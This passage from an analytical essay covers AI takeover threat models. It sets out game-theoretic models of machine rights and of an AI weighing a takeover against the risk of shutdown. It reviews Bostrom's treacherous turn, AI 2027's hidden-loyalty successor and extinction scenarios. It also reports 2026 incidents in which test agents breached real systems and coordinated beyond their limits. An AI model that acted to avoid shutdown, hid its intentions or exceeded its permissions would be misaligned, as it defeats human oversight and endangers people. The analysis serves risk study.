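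A contract not to fight would fail too. If either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small, ordinary contracts. A machine might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own purposes. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. As in Hanson's argument about law-abiding robots, the two sides would not need to share values.

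Peace is still not guaranteed, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The longer the trade would last, the less trust peace requires. If trading is worth 5,001 in total, a side should choose it over attacking only if it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade too. At 6,000 it needs to be just over 50 per cent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 per cent.

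The two sides must also be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model, so a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth even 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, however long the trade continues. For daily exchanges, that is a discount of about 20 per cent a year, which many traders could accept, but for monthly exchanges it is only about 0.7 per cent. A 0.06 per cent risk at each exchange that the trade would end for good has the same effect. The requirement would be less strict if each exchange were worth more.

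Machines must also have a reason to go on trading. Salib and Goldstein think that specialisation like that in international trade could provide one, depending on which resource is scarce. A machine short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if it was short of energy, people would be using up energy it needed, and it might prefer to let them starve.

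The most serious objection is that rights would help machines become rich, and they could spend the money on weapons, political influence or improvements to themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, war with moderately powerful machines is practically certain, so in the worst case rights would only delay it. The law could also punish machines that own property by taking it away. Salib and Goldstein would deny machines any right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their activities private. The law could also make machines disclose how they use computing power, and set penalties according to how far an offence helped them escape control.

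This reply depends on the assumption that war is the default. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that, without rights for machines, the situation might instead resemble a stag hunt, in which peace is already possible. Granting rights could then make a manageable danger worse. Delaying war could also harm humans if it meant fighting a much stronger enemy later. Humans who expected their chance of victory to fall from 70 to 5 per cent might attack while trade was still going well.

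Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and still went to war. All of this evidence also concerns people, whose trading partners had no prospect of suddenly becoming many times more capable.

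### Trust, pre-emption and the off-switch

In January 2026, a preprint examined how fear of being switched off might lead to war. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs. It can cooperate with people, who have a chance s of shutting it down at each step, or it can pay a one-time cost C to seize control and run forever. The discount factor γ measures its patience. If γ is 0.99, each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. Cooperating is worth

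1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

and taking control is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C, so the machine gains by attacking if the cost C is less than about 48.75 steps' worth of reward. A less patient machine, with γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, would attack only if C was below about 3.7.

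Saklakov then lets people respond by trusting the machine or trying to shut it down first, while the machine can cooperate or fight. This game can have a trusting equilibrium, in which people leave the machine running and it cooperates, and a pre-emptive one, in which both attack because each expects the other to. The trusting equilibrium exists only if the machine would be worse off fighting people who trusted it than cooperating with them. If it would do better by fighting, or equally well, people who understand this will try to shut it down, and conflict follows.

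In the model, a takeover always succeeds, so it fits two sides of similar power poorly. If the machine instead succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, an attack in the first example is worth 99p − C. At even odds, that is at most 49.5, slightly less than the 50.25 from cooperating, so the machine would keep the peace even if C were zero. But if nervous people raised the chance of shutdown to 5 per cent at each step, cooperating would be worth only about 16.8, and with C at zero, a 17 per cent chance of success would be enough to make an attack worthwhile. By making shutdown more likely, people who fear an attack could give the machine a reason to launch one.

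Trust could instead discourage an attack. Saklakov's model keeps the chance of shutdown fixed even when people trust the machine. If trust reduced that chance to zero, cooperation would be worth 100, and the machine would be worse off attacking even if it was certain to win. People would have to convince it that they would never use the off-switch, and Salib and Goldstein's doubts about a right not to be deleted also apply to that promise. People would also have to believe that the machine wanted nothing else they owned, because the model leaves out any land, energy or computing power the machine might gain by winning.

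## Takeover by machines far stronger than humanity

Goldstein's theory of war applies only to two sides that can hurt each other. If the gap in power is large enough, they have almost nothing to bargain over. For example, machines with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a thousandth of the resources would refuse any deal that gave humans more than about 0.2 per cent of them. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable machines from their argument for AI rights because these "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*).

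Some wars between people have been nearly one-sided. In August 1896, the Royal Navy shelled the palace in Zanzibar because Britain objected to the new sultan. The fighting lasted about 40 minutes, killed or wounded some 500 people on the sultan's side, and injured one British sailor. Britain then installed the sultan it preferred. It wanted to decide who ruled Zanzibar and had no interest in wiping out the population. Machines with a much bigger advantage might take control without any fighting, and whether they would then kill people is a separate question.

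### From a lead in AI to control of the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. He thought an AI might gain one by improving itself, and he described the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

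Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the research, every improvement also increases the effort. The system then improves exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, but progress may stall if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before.

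The faster capability grows, the more a lead matters. Suppose two projects improve at the same pace and one is 12 weeks ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 17 per cent more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is 4,096 times as capable. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting minutes, hours or days would probably give the first project a decisive advantage, and that one lasting months or years might or might not. Over decades, rivals would have time to copy or steal the leader's work.

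Amadori and colleagues report the stronger belief that once AI automates AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Fast growth alone does not imply this. In the example, the follower is always 12 weeks behind and the ratio never changes. The leader pulls further ahead only if its own pace increases first, perhaps because it can buy more computers. But a constant lead might be enough if the leader could disarm its rivals within 12 weeks.

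Disarming them would be difficult because a country with nuclear-armed submarines can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing its own. No advantage is decisive, then, unless it prevents retaliation. Amadori and colleagues list technologies that some experts expect to do this, including much better missile defences, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's weapons, and automated factories that produce enormous numbers of drones. None of these exists yet in a form that could prevent retaliation.

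An AI with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom discussed this case and suggested that an AI might lack some of the restraints people have, such as a dislike of huge gambles and the difficulty of getting a large organisation to agree. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an AI's decision would depend partly on its attitude to what a takeover would require it to do. A system with a strong aversion to deceiving or killing people might pass up a takeover that would otherwise serve its goals. But if takeover were very easy, even a weak desire for power could be enough.

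The argument also depends on the machines having goals that conflict with human ones. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the reasoning for this step, which is that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a chosen goal, and training may well produce a different one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence would then give such a system a strong reason to disempower humanity. But it calls the argument credible rather than established, and says that settling the matter would take extensive empirical evidence.

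### How a takeover might unfold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the case with much more confidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, every human will die. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot choose precisely what the systems will want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured a taste for energy-rich food but produced people who drink artificially sweetened cola. In their view, a superintelligence would want things nobody intended, and people would not be the best means of getting them.

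In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer, secretly acquires money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on machines. They do not offer this as a forecast. They point out that someone playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves.

The comparison with chess is limited because the program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. With only a king and a pawn against a full set, it would lose to any competent player. A newly built superintelligence would have no army, factories or land, and it would depend on people for electricity. It would have to acquire many such resources before its intelligence could decide the outcome. This is why most takeover stories include a long period in which the machine hides its intentions. Bostrom called the end of that period the "treacherous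 turn", when a system that has behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a period in detail. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their best system is working against them, while a Chinese project is only months behind. The story has two endings, depending on whether the company slows down. In the "race" ending, a committee narrowly votes to carry on. The system designs a successor loyal to itself instead of the company, and officials come to rely on the successor's excellent advice. Both countries hand over more and more of their economies and armed forces to AI, and the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty that in fact serves the machines. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion, the machines kill nearly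 everyone with biological weapons.

Hardly anyone in this story resists, because life is getting better until the last year. People give away most of their power voluntarily, as in the gradual route, but they would not have if they had known what the systems wanted. Some steps are easy to doubt. For instance, the two countries' systems have to trust each other enough to conspire, even though machines would face some of the same commitment problems that people do.

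### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Agents from two leading laboratories had acted outside the limits their developers had set.

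These incidents make one part of the takeover argument, instrumental convergence, more credible. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Nobody had given them a goal related to power, yet hundreds of them worked together to get into a system they had no permission to enter, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to find that its own agents had probably been responsible.

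The incidents are much weaker evidence that machines could take over. The agents were in tests that called for hacking, so their willingness to hack is unsurprising, and METR's finding does not suggest that they were seeking lasting control. People discovered what had happened, contained the agents and paused some training. To take over, machines would have to defeat that kind of response or avoid provoking it. The containment of these agents shows that a system can break its limits without being anywhere near a decisive advantage, but it does not prove that people could contain far more capable agents.

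### Takeover and extermination

Humanity could go extinct without a machine takeover. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended the killing. It gives one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who holds power as people die out |
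|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, outnumber human voters and consumers, and cover farmland with solar panels until people starve | Machines |
| States | Automated defences respond to each other's attacks until the fighting becomes a world war | Governments that cannot stop their own weapons |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and fails to bargain with the vaccine | Governments and companies, fighting each other |
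| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity to end rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Human governments, until the attack |
| AI systems | Two systems seize power, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the survivors as raw material | Machines |

The list covers every possible mass killing, because each is either intended by someone or not, but it doesn't show how likely each story is. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, although a population that lost its place in the economy might shrink that way, as the farm horse population did.

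Machines seize power in only one of the five stories, and they start exterminating people only once they have built an economy that can run without humans. A significant minority of humans side with the machines. The survivors of the war live pleasant lives at first, many of them in love with AI companions, so the takeover might seem to have ended well if judged only by those years.

The word "disempowerment" can cover very different outcomes. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the AI entrepreneur Matthew Barnett complained that it could describe people who receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well. Most people would much prefer this to extinction.

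### Why machines in control might kill people

One reason a superintelligence might kill people is that they could build another one, which might be a serious rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be much easier than watching all of them closely enough to stop every secret attempt to build one.

The machines would have options besides killing people and total surveillance, though killing might be the easier of those two. People could not train a rival machine without advanced chips, which come from a small number of enormous factories. Machines that had already defeated the world's armies could probably shut those factories and guard the sites. People would pose the greatest threat to the machines during the takeover, when they still had chips, weapons and some chance of winning.

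People might also die as a side effect. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the machines seek land for solar panels without any hostility towards the people who live off it. Pollution harmless to machines could poison people, and waste heat from rapidly growing industry could make the planet too hot for them. A long reply to Soares's post warns that machines developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but it puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 per cent than to 99. It estimates that killing people would increase the machines' resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

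Machines might instead keep people because they were useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes a superintelligence that is misaligned, greedy and stronger than humanity, and argues that it would still take only some of what people make. Suppose, as an invented example, that people would produce 100 units if they kept everything, and proportionally less as the machine takes a larger share. If it takes 90 per cent, they produce 10 units and it gets 9. If it takes half, they produce 50 and it gets 25, which is the most it can get. People could also threaten to produce only enough to survive, which would give a patient machine a reason to pay for goods in advance.

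The protection disappears if the machine has a better use for the land. If it could make 30 units by clearing the people away and running the land itself, it would gain more than by taking half their output. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, on a 2026 book by Gregory Stock, presents people as already so obliging that a superintelligence would not need to enslave them. Being good servants would protect people only until robots could do the same work for less.

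### The price of Earth's sunlight

Sparing people could be extremely cheap for machines that had spread through the solar system. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth intercepts only a tiny part of its light. At Earth's distance from the Sun, D, the light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πD². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. The share it receives is therefore

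πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)²

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that having to give up very little is not a reason to give it up. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send $77 to anyone who asks. He might spend it on something he wanted, but mainly because he wanted it, not because he could easily afford it. If a machine did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, far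 less than the sunlight that falls on Earth.

According to Yudkowsky, trade does not solve the problem either. Even if people and machines each specialised in what they did relatively best, the machines might still use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what they value than people could.

Yudkowsky is right that machines with no concern for people would have no reason to leave the gap. But the gap would give up so little sunlight that very slight concern would be enough. A machine would spare Earth if it valued human survival at more than one part in 2.2 billion of everything else it could get from the Sun. Systems that learn from an enormous amount of human writing might plausibly end up caring that much. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that Arnault couldn't afford to spend $77 on every possible thing, so a machine would need to care about people in particular, not just be willing to give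 a little away.

The machines' care would also have to be for people as they are. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the machines preserve records of human brains and breed human-like creatures that approve of everything they do. Such machines care slightly about something related to humanity, but this does not help humanity.

Sparing farmland would also be a much greater sacrifice early on, while the machines were confined to Earth and could not collect the rest of the Sun's output. Farmland covers about 9 per cent of the planet's surface, so leaving it alone would mean giving up a noticeable share of the energy within reach. People would need to survive this period to benefit from the machines' later abundance of sunlight, but it is also when people would pose the greatest threat to the machines.

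### Machines with no need of people

Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Employers, for example, may try to control workers they depend on but can ignore people they have no use for. Barnett expects humans and AI to coexist peacefully, though he calls human extinction a small but credible risk. He acknowledges that he stands to profit from AI, but says he formed his views before that was the case.

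*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* similarly expects machines with different goals to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because species and human groups with conflicting goals have often lived alongside each other without catastrophe. But people have also driven many animal species to extinction without particularly wanting to. The survivors are often species that people could not reach or whose habitat nobody wanted.

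Machines might move into space instead of taking over. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that a machine could escape human control by gradually building its own industry there. It would need Earth's factories for decades, so attacking people early would endanger the project. Saklakov's model of the off-switch suggests that the prospect of escape could make a takeover much less attractive. His patient machine faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step. If that risk persisted, the machine would gain from a takeover that sacrificed less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. If the risk vanished after 20 steps, the limit would fall to about 15.5.

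Mohseni accepts Barnett's point for machines that can get everything they want without taking anything from people. But he says machines could do harm without starting a war, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. A machine with limited wants might be satisfied with an asteroid, but one that always wanted more would eventually have a use for Earth too, and by then people would be unable to stop it.

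## War among humans over whether to build successors

People who expect that they couldn't stop powerful machines once built have a reason to act before anyone builds them, and they would then be fighting other people. A succession could therefore be violent even if the machines never harmed anyone. A war could also kill a great many people and prevent the succession.

Since the 1990s, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has predicted a war among humans over whether to build their successors. In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he rejected the idea of a war between humans and machines because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines were very clever. He expected people to form political parties, then turn to sabotage and assassination, and possibly fight a world war against each other.

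### De Garis's "artilect war"

*The Artilect War*, de Garis's 2008 summary of his 2005 book of the same name, uses "artilect" (artificial intellect) to mean a machine of godlike intelligence. De Garis estimates that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second and that a hand-held artilect could process 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. The artilect's speed depends on storing one bit on every atom, which he expected to be possible by about 2020. No commercial memory has come close. He calls people who want to build artilects "Cosmists" and people who oppose building them "Terrans". A third group, the "Cyborgs", want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

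De Garis (2001), in an early draft of *The Artilect War*, explains why he thinks neither side could compromise. Terrans cannot be sure that artilects would not treat humans as pests, and the only way to reduce that risk to zero is never to build them. Cosmists think a single artilect is worth more than trillions of humans. De Garis, who says he is a Cosmist at heart, imagines an alien visiting Earth 3 billion years ago and altering the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. Plants, people and Beethoven's Ninth would never have existed. To a Cosmist, banning artilects would be a similar tragedy.

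The Cyborgs could not reconcile the Terrans and the Cosmists. A component the size of a grain of sugar might do nearly all of a Cyborg's thinking, so Terrans would regard her as an artilect in disguise. The Terrans must also act before artilects are strong enough to defeat them. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize control of a world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, but the Cosmists have expected this and armed themselves.

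De Garis's Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than let billions of people die. Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, killing 10 million would save more lives than it took if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. But the Cosmists would fight back. As a made-up example, if the attack had an even chance of starting a war that killed another 2 billion people, it would have to lower the risk by more than 12 points. In the 2001 draft, new Cosmists replace the dead, and they win after perhaps several wars. A Terran who believed de Garis's whole forecast would have no reason to start the war except to gain time.

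De Garis expects "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths. He gets this figure by extending a graph of the numbers killed in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He gives no formula. If deaths grew by a constant percentage each year from 1815 to 1945 and kept growing at that rate, a war in 2090 would kill

75 million × (75 million / N)^(145/130)

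people. Here N is the number killed in the Napoleonic Wars, 75 million is the middle of his range for the Second World War, and the exponent compares the 145 years after 1945 with the 130 years before it.

| Deaths assumed for the Napoleonic Wars | Deaths predicted for a war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 260 billion |
| 1 million | 9 billion |
| 5 million | 1.5 billion |

*Professor predicts bleak future of war and machines*, in The Utah Statesman, reports that de Garis once put deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at tens of thousands. Extending his curve from that figure would predict far more deaths than there are people in the world. Many historians put the Napoleonic toll at several million. The curve has also failed since 1945, because no later war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. A war that killed the same share of humanity as that one, a little over 3 per cent,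 would kill about 270 million people today. A large nuclear war might still starve billions, but the curve is not evidence that deaths on that scale are likely.

### Whether people would form two camps

De Garis usually ends his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent do, and he thinks this division will make the conflict more bitter. However, people who attend a lecture on artilects are unlikely to be typical, and a vote about the distant future has no consequences for them.

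De Garis doubts that opinion would stay so evenly divided. His 2001 draft predicts that most people will side with the Terrans once they are frightened, and that every country will probably ban advanced artilects eventually. In a scenario he admits is speculative, the remaining Cosmists send a few hundred people to an asteroid, where they pose as miners and develop weapons such as a plague of microscopic machines. This looks more like a small, heavily armed group defying a worldwide ban than a war between two halves of humanity.

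The choice is also less stark than de Garis claims, because people can favour building artilects later, or building machines only up to some limit. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis says he is both a Cosmist and a Terran, and in his draft he recommends continuing research for decades before humanity decides.

Even bitter moral disagreement does not usually lead to war. Many Americans believe that abortion kills a human being, and American women have roughly a million abortions a year, yet anti-abortion extremists have murdered only about a dozen people. The dispute over slavery did lead to a civil war, partly because the two sides were divided along state borders and had governments that could raise armies. A dispute over AI would be much more dangerous if it also divided people along borders, or if companies had armies.

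Critch and Tsimerman tell a story about institutions in which robotics firms own machines that can mine, manufacture and fight, and staff begin to trust their employer more than their government to protect them. Employees who remain loyal to the state resign, which leaves a workforce increasingly hostile to it. Ordinary political disagreement thus turns into a fight between armed groups over who controls the robots, though nobody proposes to stop building them.

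### A handover that most people reject

The philosopher Émile Torres, who also objects to successionism on moral grounds, suggests that trying to hand the world to machines could provoke a war. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) criticizes *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo. As Torres describes it, people willingly give all power to "virtuous" AI systems, which create a utopia for them. Torres objects that advocates of this vision have not thought deeply about how the transition would unfold.

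Torres claims that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over, and that the few who do have far too much influence. Torres thinks most people would still refuse if they understood what was being proposed, although some advocates expect that understanding to win everyone over. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds that many people who reject successionism still want transformed humans to replace the present species. Opponents of successionism might therefore resist these people too, as de Garis's Terrans resist the Cyborgs. Torres presents the argument as a hypothesis about what might happen and advocates only debate and persuasion in response.

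Torres cites no survey showing that opposition is almost unanimous, but a large majority would be enough for the argument. A stronger objection from defenders of a handover is that people rarely go to war over gradual changes that make their lives more comfortable. Opposing a change is also much easier than risking one's life to stop it. Hardly anyone in *AI 2027* resists the machines, and if humans become obsolete gradually, there is no particular day on which to begin a revolt. De Garis partly agrees, since he expects the public to tolerate increasingly clever machines until one of them does something terrible.

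This answer makes war look less likely, but it is a poor defence of the handover because it works best if nobody asks people to consent. A referendum on machine rule would give opponents a date and a cause to organise around, but also a way to stop the plan without fighting.

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which humans fight a world war over whether to accept a machine government. A strong taboo forbids AGI systems to affect people without their consent, but companies evade it by having AGI give the orders and human employees carry them out. The taboo does not cover narrower systems, such as those that write social media posts. One of these narrower systems bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into stealing a copy of an AGI, then asks the AGI to take over the internet. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Without a referendum,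 more than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept them as their new government. A world war breaks out between those people and everyone else, and the minority wins because the machines help it.

People can accept machine rule without being Cosmists. Some work for the company that made the robots and know what the machines can do, and many want to ally with a rising power. If people side with whoever they expect to win, their earlier opinions of machine rule are poor predictors of how many would fight it.

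### Preventive war between states

States already have armies, whereas de Garis's camps would have to build them. A country that expected AI to give a rival a decisive advantage might attack before that happened, just as humans might attack machines before the machines became more powerful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether the United States or China would launch such an attack.

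Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that one country would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might also fail to destroy the programme. Bombing data centres might do more damage, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and the researchers find it hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

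An example with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. Suppose domination by a rival would do a country 100 units of harm. Attacking the rival would do the country 30 units of harm on average, including the risk of retaliation, and would have an even chance of stopping the rival's programme. The attack is worthwhile only if leaders think the rival is otherwise more than 60 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction might put the chance at 2 per cent. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raised the average harm from attacking above 50 units, the attack would not be worthwhile even if leaders were certain the rival would otherwise gain that advantage.

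But disbelief could vanish quickly. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself at an explosive rate. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the example, leaders' estimates might rise from 2 to 80 per cent within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate.

Disbelief also leads officials to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Warning them could make a preventive war more or less likely, depending on what they conclude. Officials who decide that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world have a reason to race or to attack. If they decide instead that nobody could control it, they have a reason to stop and to ask their rival to stop, although they might consider attacking a rival that refused.

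Governments could also misjudge each other. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two rivals might both think they were ahead, and one might not know that hackers had compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Yet a government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might still be quick to fire in a crisis. A crisis is most likely over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Critch and Tsimerman add that automation could make countries more self-sufficient, so they would lose less trade by going to war.

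There may be less of a race to superintelligence so far than American politicians claim. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to get there first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They worry that talk of a race could cause one.

### What would make war less likely

A verifiable limit on AI development would weaken the motive for preventive war, because each country could see that its rival was not about to leap ahead. Inspectors could count chips and monitor the large data centres that advanced AI needs today. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. De Garis similarly argued that if people could build artilects in their basements, democracies would have to spy on their citizens much as police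 states do.

Governments could instead develop advanced AI together through an international agency. The United States proposed shared control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but it wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first. A country with a lead in AI would face the same dispute. Shared control also would not satisfy Terrans, who oppose building superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail. Such research would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it, which would benefit its rivals too.

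People who refuse to live under machine rule would need a guarantee of their own, perhaps covering their land, their income and their right to govern themselves. The guarantee would have the same commitment problem as any other deal with machines that keep growing stronger. It would be easier to believe if those who refused kept some leverage, such as control of the chip factories, and if each stage of a handover required a new vote. But it would not satisfy someone who thought the machines might kill everyone.

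Cosmists would also need a reason to keep the peace. Under a permanent ban, they would have little to lose by going underground, as they do in de Garis's story. If the ban came up for review every ten years, the more patient among them could wait and campaign for a different result. Terrans might accept regular reviews as long as they expected to win the next vote.

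## Whether peace would last once machines no longer need people

Even if machines came to power without a war, peace would still have to last once robots could mine metal, make chips and repair power lines without human help. Lovelock expected humans and machines to keep the peace because they would need each other. Mohseni asks what happens when only one side still needs the other. His model leaves out fighting and tests whether a peaceful bargain with AI would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI.

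He argues that people who expect a lasting partnership confuse two benchmarks. Mutualism leaves each party better off than it would be without the other, but bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if no deal were reached (its disagreement point), which can be much lower. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for "protection" prefers paying to having his windows smashed, and nobody gets hurt, but he was better off before the gang arrived.

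### The model

Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human share | x | The part of the resources that humans get; the AI gets 1 − x |
| Human productivity | s | How much people can do with their resources, set at 1 before AI |
| Restoring share | xₕ | The share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI |
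| Sustaining share | x̄ | The share needed to keep up human labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| Independence | θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help, from 0 to 1 |
| Capability | κ | How much of its own goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources |
| Alignment | α | The weight the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| Humans' cost of conflict | δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
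| AI's cost of conflict | γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| AI's bargaining power | p | Advantages such as patience and speed, from 0 to 1 |

Human welfare is

h = 1 − e^(−sx)

Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, s is 10, and humans need a share of only 0.1 to be as well off as before. In general, the share they need is xₕ = 1/s.

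The AI's output is κ(1 − x) as long as humans get at least the sustaining share. If they get less, it falls to θκ(1 − x). The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × output + αh

An AI with α at 0 gives people resources only to pay for what they supply.

If bargaining fails, humans are left with (1 − δ) × 0.63. The AI is left with what it could achieve alone, minus the cost of conflict. Mohseni assumes that the two sides reach the deal that maximises

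(humans' gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point.

### What exchange alone can protect

Take an AI that does not care about people at all. With every resource and no human help, it produces θκ. In partnership with humans it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is above xₕ. Both sides can therefore gain only if

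θ < 1 − xₕ

as long as the sustaining share is no larger than the restoring share. With s at 10, exchange can protect humans only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. At 0.95, the AI would give them at most 0.05 of the resources, and they need 0.1.

Capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. A far more capable AI that needed humans just as much would have no more reason to abandon them. The danger comes from the AI's independence from people, which is distinct from capability but usually grows with it.

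Even below 0.9, a mutually beneficial deal is only possible, and the two sides may agree on a worse one. Suppose that the AI is half independent, that humans would lose half their old welfare if talks failed, and that a very small share is enough to sustain human labour. Solving the model for three levels of bargaining power gives these results:

| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human welfare (0.63 before AI) | AI's output, as a percentage of its maximum |
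|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 92 |
| Close to 1 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 96 |

All three deals are peaceful, and in each the AI gets far more than the 50 per cent it could get alone. But in the last two, humans are worse off than if they had never built it. Although their work is worth a great deal to the AI, they cannot make it give them what they need in return.

Mohseni solved the model without alignment for 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that bargaining power can matter about as much as need.

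Humans could also protect themselves by threatening damage. A fully independent AI would accept a deal that keeps humans above their old standard only if γ is greater than xₕ. With s at 10, people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If they could destroy 20 units of output, that would be a fifth of the maximum for an AI with a capability of 100, but only a fiftieth for one with a capability of 1,000. A peace based on this threat is not mutualism either, because the AI would be better off without humans.

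### How much the machines would have to care

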